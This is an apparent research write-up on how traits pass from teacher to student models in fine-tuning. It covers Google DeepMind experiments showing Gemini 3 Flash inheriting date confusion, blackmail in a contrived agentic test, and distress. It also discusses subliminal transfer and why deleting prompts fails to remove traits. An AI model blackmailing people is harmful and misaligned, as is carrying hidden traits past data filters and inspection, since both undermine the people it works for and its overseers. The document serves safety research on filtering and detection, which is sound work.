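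For the multiple-choice datasets, the students learned only the label of the chosen option. The two students in a pair therefore received identical data except where their teachers disagreed, so any difference in their opinions must come from those questions. The teachers got about a quarter of the MMLU questions and more than half of the GSM8K questions wrong, so they could have disagreed often. A useful test would be to train students only on questions that both teachers answered correctly. The two multiple-choice datasets would then be identical, and any remaining gap between the students' opinions would have to be chance. For GSM8K, the final answers would match but the written reasoning could still differ, so a remaining gap would show that the wording passed on the preference.

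### Traits that Gemini inherits

In a later update from the team that had compared Gemini with and without its later training, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers looked into a practical failure. Removing SFT examples with an unwanted behaviour often does surprisingly little to remove the behaviour from the trained model. They studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash had after SFT:

- *Date confusion*: the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year.
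- *Blackmail*: the model blackmails someone in a highly contrived test in which it acts as an agent.
- *Negative emotion*: the model expresses distress or frustration after a user tells it repeatedly that it is wrong.

To find where these traits came from, the researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data for Olmo 3, a model that didn't show the traits. They used four sets of answers to these prompts. One set was the original answers, which two other reasoning models had written, and the others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

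Date confusion and blackmail depended largely on the source of the answers. With the same prompts and student, both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher and mostly disappeared with Olmo's original answers. Across the three named teachers, students tended to have more of a trait when their teachers had more of it. However, students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and committed blackmail more often.

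Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, and with those prompts it made little difference which teacher had answered. Pretraining seems to matter too, because Olmo's base model expressed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after both were trained on the same Olmo data. The Olmo prompts may not show a model how to react to repeated criticism, in which case the model would rely on what it learned in pretraining.

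### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The researchers mixed the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro with Olmo's originals. In random mixtures, date confusion rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers, while a smaller share was enough to produce blackmail. The researchers then focused on small groups of prompts that seemed likely to matter. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 for which either answer involved role-play.

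| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Present |

Replacing the answers to 5–7% of the prompts was therefore enough to remove a trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind's researchers deleted every prompt with a date in either answer, whether or not Gemini had expressed doubt about the date, so the failure isn't due to a filter that was too narrow.

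One possible explanation comes from the persona selection model, in which training is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Suppose the other training data leave two characters equally likely, one that doubts the date in half of its answers about recent documents and one that never does. Training on ten answers that accept the date multiplies the odds of the doubting character by (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Deleting ten prompts instead leaves the odds at one to one, and the thousands of Gemini answers that remain may still fit the doubting character.

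A more ordinary explanation also fits. The remaining answers may contain mild forms of the behaviour that a filter misses, and the model may extend them to the cases that the deletion left without examples. Olmo's answers would prevent this by showing the model what to do in those cases. Google DeepMind's researchers don't claim to know which explanation is right. Either way, the persona account needs some refinement, because the three traits behaved too differently for a single "Gemini-like" character to explain them all.

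Blackmail was easier to bring back than date confusion. When all the other answers came from Olmo's data, Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts were enough to raise the blackmail rate. On each of these prompts, either Gemini or the original Olmo answer had refused a request. The researchers suspect that Gemini commits blackmail in this test because it readily plays a role, and that many kinds of answer can teach that readiness. If so, the student may have learned the readiness to play a role from its teacher, with blackmail as one result. Olmo's own blackmail rate was zero, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Olmo rarely noticed that it had an opportunity for blackmail.

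Subliminal learning is a less likely cause. The researchers cite the different initial weights of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as evidence against it, but that argument is weaker now that Tang and colleagues have found transfer between unrelated models. A better reason for doubt is that the influence was concentrated in prompts obviously connected to the trait. If the signal were hidden evenly throughout everything Gemini wrote, replacing the answers about dates would have left more than 90% of it in place.

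### What this means for filtering data

A filter removes examples that express a trait openly. The number experiments show that a trait can, under some conditions, pass through data in which no reader would find it. In the Gemini experiments, the relevant examples were easy to find, but deleting them didn't help because the model learned the trait from the rest of the data. Filtering may still help, because the openly expressed examples would otherwise add to what the model learns in other ways.

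For traits like date confusion, a better method is to keep the prompts and get new answers from a teacher that lacks the trait. The new teacher brings traits of its own, so a developer who used Kimi's answers to remove one of Gemini's habits would need to check what else those answers had introduced. Google DeepMind's researchers point out that inheritance can also be useful, because once reinforcement learning has given one model a good behaviour, its answers can pass that behaviour on to later models relatively easily.

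Testing the teacher first is sensible, but it doesn't show for certain what the student will learn. The Gemini students committed blackmail more often than their teachers did. In on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences for bears passed on very different amounts of that preference, depending on how they had learned it. Teachers that had learned it from statements at the end of documents transmitted much more than those trained on statements at the beginning. First-person statements gave the teacher a stronger preference than third-person statements did, but less of it reached the student.

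Developers can also inspect the student instead of the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations on the first few tokens of random web text before and after fine-tuning. For a Qwen model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on numbers, the words most closely associated with the difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though the web text was unrelated to animals. A model given this kind of information identified the general purpose of various fine-tuning runs more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the fine-tuned models. But mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of these traces. A student trained on a broad collection of a teacher's answers, as in normal post-training, might therefore inherit a trait without leaving such obvious traces.
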